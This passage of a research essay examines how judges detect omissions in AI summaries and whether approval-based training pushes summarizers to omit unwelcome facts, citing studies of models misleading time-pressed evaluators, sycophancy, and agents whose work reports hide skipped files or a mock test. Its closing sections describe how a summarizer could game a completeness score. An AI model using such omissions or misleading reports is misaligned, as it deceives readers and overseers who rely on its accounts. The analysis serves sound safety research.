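The single prompt finds more omissions than the separate checks and costs about five cents a note, compared with 45 cents. But it returns only a score, while the separate checks identify the missing fact. Both methods miss most omissions. The separate checks are also weak at detecting false additions, so they need to be used with a faithfulness judge.

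A list of facts can omit one, and then nobody looks for the missing fact. The program listed 646 of the 650 facts that the researchers had recorded for consultations they wrote themselves. Chen and colleagues found much larger gaps in answer keys written by models. In one test, even ten attempts combined contained at most 55% of the acceptable answers, and in a working system with 43,227 scored items, errors of omission outnumbered wrong inclusions by ten to one. Some of those models had to think of the answers themselves, whereas a transcript already contains the facts. A fact buried in a technical appendix is probably harder to list than one a patient states aloud, but easier than one the model has to recall.

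The program must also judge how important each missing fact is. A physician on the research team reviewed ten of the missing facts that the program had graded critical, and at first agreed with the grade for only one. After reconsidering the context, the physician agreed on six, and thought that all ten mattered clinically. Extending the rule to less important facts raised detection to 59.0%, but the program then flagged 35.7% of the correct notes. It would probably wrongly flag even more summaries that are much shorter than their sources, because they have to leave out many less important facts.

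A model can also miss an omission when the missing fact appears elsewhere in the note. A doctor may leave a finding out of the examination section but mention it later when explaining the diagnosis. Of 57 such omissions, the separate checks caught none and the single prompt caught four. A careful reader could still find the fact, but someone who reads only the examination section would miss it.

Real notes are less complete than the corrected ones in the test. On 261 notes from commercial AI scribes, the separate checks flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 22.4% of those in which a review panel had verified no error. For the single prompt, the figures were 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these apparent false alarms may have been omissions that the panel missed. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt flagged only 5.2% of the notes with no verified error, but also only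 32.2% of those with a verified omission. In 34 of the 45 notes with a verified omission that the separate checks flagged, they named the same missing fact as the panel.

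## Would an approval-seeking summarizer tend to leave things out?

A judge's blind spots matter more when a summarizer learns from the judge's scores. Developers commonly train language models on approval: people or other models choose the better of two outputs, and training makes outputs like the chosen one more likely. Developers and customers also select on approval when they keep the model, or the draft, that evaluators rate highest. An approval-seeking summarizer is a model shaped by either process, whether or not the summaries that evaluators like also serve the reader. The best evidence from summarization itself is against the simple argument that such a model will tend to leave things out, though parts of that argument hold up well.

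### The incentive

The argument assumes that some true content lowers approval, since evaluators may dislike bad news or a caveat that spoils a clear conclusion. A summary can include such a fact, misstate it or leave it out. Evaluators often catch misstatements but seldom catch omissions, so leaving the fact out earns the most approval on average. Training or selection on approval therefore favours summaries that omit such facts.

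Suppose the hospital's managers have already praised the new pump software in public, and they rate the summaries of the trial. Their approval of a summary drops by 1 unit if it mentions the failed alarms and by 10 units for each error they detect, whether it is a false statement or an omission. They catch 60% of false statements and 5% of omissions. All these numbers are invented.

| What the summary does about the failed alarms | Chance of detection | Expected loss of approval |
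|---|---|---|
| Reports them | does not apply | 1 |
| States that every alarm sounded | 60% | 0.60 × 10 = 6 |
| Leaves them out | 5% | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 |

If c is the cost of including the fact, L the loss from a detected omission and d the chance of detection, omission pays when:

d < c ÷ L

With these numbers the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, so omission pays until the managers catch 10% of omissions.

The conclusion depends on the assumptions. If the managers regarded an omission as a matter of judgement and deducted only 4 units for it, the summarizer would still gain by omitting the alarms as long as they caught fewer than 25% of omissions. But if they also gave a fuller summary 0.6 units of credit for thoroughness, reporting the alarms would lose only 0.4 units on balance, less than the 0.5 lost by leaving them out, and the incentive to omit them would disappear.

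An evaluator who often accuses complete summaries of omissions gives a summarizer little reason to be complete, so the relevant figure is how much an omission raises the chance of a penalty. For the best ordinary judge in Fox and colleagues' test, the increase was only 1.8 percentage points. An omission would then lose the summarizer 0.18 units on average, well below what it would gain. For their single prompt that lists the facts and then checks them, the increase was 30.7 points. The average loss would then be about 3 units, and reporting the alarms would be the better choice.

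A model can come to omit things more often without intending to hide anything. Suppose a model omits the alarms at random in 20% of its drafts, and a developer generates eight drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. If the drafts are otherwise equally good and the omission raises the score slightly, the chosen draft omits the alarms whenever at least one of the eight does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. Selection alone has roughly quadrupled the omission rate. Real drafts differ in many other ways, so the effect would be weaker. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of selection as a mild form of optimization that needs no training. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect more gradually, by making high-scoring outputs more likely.

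*Truthful AI* (2021) compares training on people's reactions with how writers learn which headlines get more clicks. It predicts that such training will not, by default, produce truthful systems for tasks like writing headlines, because judging whether a statement is true takes more effort than judging whether it is appealing. Judging whether a headline omits something important probably takes even more effort, because it requires reading the article.

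### Should readers treat silence as bad news?

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows a product's faults and can keep quiet about them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that this doesn't work under certain conditions, because buyers should read silence as bad news.

Suppose a vendor knows its software's safety grade, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and every grade is equally likely. The vendor can publish the grade or say nothing, but it cannot lie. If buyers assumed that silent vendors had an average grade of 3, vendors with a 4 or a 5 would publish. Buyers would then expect silent vendors to average 2, so vendors with a 3 would publish too. That would lower the expected grade to 1.5, so vendors with a 2 would also publish, leaving only vendors with a 1, who have nothing to gain by publishing.

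If people read summaries this way, omission would not pay. The head of nursing would notice that Summary A doesn't mention alarms and assume the worst. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why the reasoning can fail. If buyers think that the vendor might not know its own grade, silence has an innocent explanation. Suppose half of the vendors never tested their software. Vendors with a 1 or a 2 can now hide among them, and the average grade of a silent vendor is:

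(0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (1 + 2) ÷ 5) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 2 ÷ 5) = 1.8 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.6

A vendor with a 2 does better by keeping quiet, while a vendor with a 3 still publishes.

An omission from a summary has even more possible innocent explanations. The model may have missed the fact, treated it as minor or run out of room. Summary A also leaves out countless subjects, and the head of nursing can't assume the worst about all of them. Readers need a particular question in mind before an omission can make them suspicious. This is one reason to ask trial authors, as Hopewell and colleagues do, to state when no important harm occurred. If every summary had to include a line on safety failures, readers would have reason to be suspicious when that line was missing.

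Readers may also be too trusting even when the writer clearly knows the facts. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game in which senders had private information and receivers had to act without it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information.

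People who rate summaries probably get little feedback of that kind, because they score one summary and move on to the next without learning what happened to anyone who relied on the first. The senders in the game also had to form a belief about their audience. A summarizer can do without one, because selecting for high ratings can favour whatever raters fail to question.

### What raters reward

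The study by Stiennon and colleagues is a good test of the incentive argument because it trained summarizers on human approval. Paid raters compared pairs of summaries, mostly of posts from the discussion site Reddit, and made about 65,000 comparisons in all. The researchers then trained a reward model, r, to predict the raters' choices. For a post x and two summaries y₁ and y₂, the predicted chance that a rater prefers y₁ is:

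P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Finally, the researchers trained the summarizer, a GPT-3-style model, to write summaries that r scored highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.

Raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Models trained on feedback scored higher on all four than models trained only to imitate human summaries, and coverage improved the most. If the raters had mostly overlooked omissions, coverage should have stagnated or fallen. Coverage also correlated strongly with the overall score across models.

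The raters also penalized omissions in news summaries. They preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human-written reference summary. This surprised the researchers, who examined the 20 most lopsided cases. In 13, the reference left out one of the article's key points, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article.

Some raters accepted an inaccuracy in exchange for better coverage. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 dreads shopping for a wedding dress and is having trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentions both problems but adds that she is unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she never explicitly says. The other is accurate but reports only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first summary and three chose the second. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the trade-off,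 so it doesn't show how often raters make that choice.

The models trained on feedback learned to write longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of the larger model's advantage over its imitation-trained counterpart. The reward model was also more biased toward length than the raters were. When an editor improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time. When the improvement lengthened the summary, both figures were about 89%. Optimizing a summarizer heavily for this reward model's score should therefore encourage padding more than omission.

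These conditions made omissions unusually easy to notice, though. The posts were no longer than about 500 tokens, so raters could read one in a couple of minutes. The researchers trained the raters, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest. Their instructions listed the qualities of a good summary roughly in order of importance, and capturing the essence of the post came first and accuracy third. On the seven-point scales, a summary that lacked one important piece of information got a 4 for coverage, and one that made a substantial unsupported statement got a 4 for accuracy. Other researchers have since reused parts of these instructions. For example, *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) gives a model judge almost the same definition of coverage, word for word.

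The raters also had no stake in the events described, such as a stranger's wedding. The study shows that careful, disinterested people reward coverage of ordinary content in short texts. It doesn't test whether raters reward coverage of facts they would rather not read, and the argument that an approval-seeking summarizer would leave things out starts from those facts.

### Less careful raters

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied crowdworkers who had no such training. They judged news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. One group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important, and another group checked the same outputs for ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the request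 lowered it much less.

Omission was not one of the ten types, so crowdworkers could mark a summary down for including irrelevant material but had no box for leaving out relevant material. The study therefore can't show how much omissions affect approval, but it shows that crowdworkers miss many false statements. Hosking and colleagues had models write in different tones, then compared the share of outputs that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong with the share the researchers found when they carefully checked a sample themselves.

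| Tone requested | Marked wrong by crowdworkers | Marked wrong by researchers | Most that crowdworkers can have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No special tone | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is a rough estimate because the researchers checked only a sample, and it assumes that every error the crowdworkers marked was real. Even so, it undermines the argument's claim that evaluators often catch false statements. If the hospital's managers caught only 9% of them, a false statement about the alarms would lose the summarizer 0.9 units, less than the 1 unit it would lose by telling the truth. Evaluators that careless would reward falsehood as well as omission. Omission would still lose it less if they caught omissions less often, but the gap would be much smaller than in the table of invented numbers.

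The crowdworkers liked assertive writing. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, although some of this may be because better answers are also more assertive. This preference could encourage a summarizer to drop qualifiers, such as the fact that the pump trial covered only two wards. This is an inference, since the experiment varied the tone of the outputs and did not count their qualifiers. The crowdworkers also preferred longer responses until they became repetitive, which again discourages leaving out whole facts.

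### Does training raise approval faster than quality?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when evaluators are short of time. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The researchers compared each model before and after training on a reward that imitated human judgement.

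| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often, so flaws in the original reward seem to have caused the misleading answers.

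Some of the misleading arguments resemble omission, because the models picked out fragments of the passage that supported a wrong answer. Even evaluators who checked the fragments against the passage found it hard to tell that the argument was misleading. But the trained models also invented evidence, which evaluators found more convincing than evidence invented by the untrained models. Training for approval in this study therefore encouraged convincing falsehoods as well as selective quotation. None of the tasks was summarization, and Wen and colleagues did not measure how much of the misleading effect came from selection.

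*Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues more broadly that models become indifferent to the truth when they exploit flaws in their reward, and that one result is paltering, which means using true statements to mislead.

The first premise, that unwelcome content lowers approval, has weaker support than one might expect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human preferences to see whether people prefer responses that agree with the user. They placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, with responses that omit relevant concerns on the agreeable side of neutral. The preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common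 result in all three.

Much of this preference was for agreement with true claims, but the collections differed where agreement was wrong. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, users of the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values, the margin was −2.3 points. So whether bad news lowers approval seems to depend heavily on who is judging and what they have been asked to do. The figures combine all seven kinds of response, so they don't show how much of the preference is for omission.

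Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small Llama model using model judges with different written rubrics. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. The social harmony rubric, for example, rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values. The gap grew during training but was modest, especially since the researchers had chosen the values to produce it. When they chose values at random, training sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

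A separate test found a larger effect from putting a short profile of the user just before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A summarizer told that its reader championed the pump software might similarly play down the alarms, although these tests used replies to users' claims, not summaries of documents.

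### When models report on their own work

AI agents that carry out long tasks usually finish with a report to the user. The report summarizes the record of what the agent did, and the unwelcome facts are the parts of the task that the agent skipped or that went wrong. Users often see little besides the report, so their approval is likely to favour reports that omit these facts.

Agents sometimes leave out the fact that their work is incomplete. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks with a set of required files, and the agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on incomplete runs were misleading, meaning that they either claimed a complete review or failed to disclose the gap. The percentages combine the two, so they don't show which was more common.

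*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested whether a plugin could start on its own with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user in its report that the plugin would start normally, but did not mention that the test had used a mock client. The assurance was false, and the user's next attempt hung.

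Simple counts of omissions are less informative, because a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. In 5,115 sessions with coding agents, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that the reports mentioned on average only 9.4% of the agents' actions, but a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. It is more useful to look at sessions in which the developer later changed or removed the agent's work, where reports omitted slightly more, by about 1.6 percentage points. Only 5.3% of the claims in the reports were about something the agent had not done.

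These results fit the incentive argument, but they don't show that training on approval is the cause. An agent may fail to mention an unread file because it lost track of the file. None of the studies above tests the cause directly. A direct test would plant pairs of equally important facts in a set of documents, one welcome to the raters and one unwelcome, and count how often a summarizer reported each kind before and after training on the raters' approval.

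### Rewarding completeness directly

If approval doesn't reliably reward completeness, developers can add completeness to the reward. For *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) had 13 models summarize documents from seven collections, including news, government reports and meetings, and had language models score the summaries. The resulting dataset, FeedSum, has about 125,000 document-summary pairs. They used it to train Llama 3 8B with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected summaries without a separate reward model. Some versions learned from a single overall score from 1 to 5, and others from FineSurE's scores for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, either averaged or one at a time.

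| Feedback used in training | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Overall score from a large model | 87.8% | 59.5% | 51.4% |
| Average of the three FineSurE scores | 93.1% | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| Faithfulness only | 94.2% | 57.7% | 68.6% |
| Completeness only | 84.6% | 64.0% | 43.8% |
| Conciseness only | 87.7% | 49.3% | 89.2% |

Training on an overall score, the closest thing here to plain approval, raised completeness slightly. Rewarding faithfulness alone lowered completeness by only 0.6 points, so the model evidently removed few key facts, even though deleting riskier claims can in theory raise a faithfulness score. Rewarding conciseness lowered completeness by 9 points, so at least in this experiment, pressure to be brief caused far more omission than pressure to be accurate.

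Rewarding completeness alone raised completeness but slightly lowered the other two scores. Rewarding the average of the three scores improved all of them, though completeness rose by only 3.1 points while conciseness rose by 20.9. The same large model produced both the training feedback and these test scores, which may have inflated the results. Human annotators who checked a smaller sample also found an improvement, with completeness rising from 63.6% to 69.7%.

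A summarizer can also learn to leave things out through imitation, without any approval involved. When Song, Yun and colleagues trained the same model to copy the human-written summaries in the source collections, completeness fell from 58.3% to 49.6%.

Feedback increased the share of key facts that summaries included, but this measure counts all key facts equally, so it doesn't show whether the trained model became more likely to report the one that matters most. The way the researchers chose their training pairs makes this doubtful. The rejected summary's average across the three scores had to be at least 20 points below the preferred summary's. Summary A, which omits the failed alarms, and Summary C, which reports them, have identical scores, so they could never form a pair. Even adding the alarms to Summary A as a seventh sentence would raise its completeness by 10 points and its average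 by only 3.3. Training on pairs chosen this way could therefore teach the importance of the alarms only indirectly.

### Gaming a known list

If the reward includes a list of key facts, a summarizer can learn to cover those facts instead of what the reader needs. The studies above do not test this, so what follows is inference from how the scores work.

The easiest way to score well is to leave out whatever the list of key facts leaves out. FeedSum's lists come from existing human-written summaries, and some are very short. The interviews in the training set average 1,374 words, but their lists average only 2.6 key facts. A summary that conveyed only those two or three facts would score 100% for completeness and conciseness. A model can learn to do this without seeing the lists, by picking up the habits of the people who wrote the underlying summaries. For example, if they rarely mentioned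 equipment failures, the model would learn to rarely mention them too.

A summarizer can also trade one fact for another. Suppose a developer combines approval with completeness:

reward = approval + λ × completeness

Here λ sets how much completeness counts. With the invented numbers, leaving out the failed alarms gains 0.5 units of approval. If every key fact counts equally and the length is fixed, the summarizer can replace the alarms with the nurses' opinion of the new screen, as Summary A does, and lose no completeness. No value of λ would then make reporting the alarms score higher. With the earlier weight of 5 for the alarms, the swap lowers completeness from 10/14 to 6/14, and reporting the alarms scores higher once λ exceeds 1.75. Raising λ therefore discourages this omission only if the alarms carry more weight than the fact that replaces them.

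A subtler method is to mention the fact in a way that satisfies the judge but doesn't inform the reader. A lenient judge might accept "Alarm performance varied" as covering the failure, or a clause mentioning the failure at the end of a long sentence about how much the nurses liked the software. A stricter judge would reject the vague wording, but the buried clause does state the fact, and a completeness score doesn't account for where the fact appears.

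The risk is greater when a model writes the list. *ReFeed* (2025), a method for revising summaries in response to FineSurE's feedback, uses a model to extract the key facts from the document because its source collections have no human-made lists. This is reasonable when the model that writes the lists is fixed. But if a developer trained one model both to write lists and to score well on them, the model could raise its score by writing lists that were easy to satisfy, and it would leave out the awkward facts first.

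Keeping the list secret helps against memorization but not against a model that has learned what such lists usually contain. Occasional thorough checks may work better because they are more likely to catch the omission of facts that nobody listed in advance. In the invented example, omission stops benefiting the summarizer when detection reaches 10%. If ordinary raters catch 5% of omissions, an auditor who found every omission would need to check only about one summary in 19 to reach 10%, and one who found half would need to check one in nine. The penalties would have to influence training or the choice of model, and the auditor would have to read the whole pump report, including the appendix.
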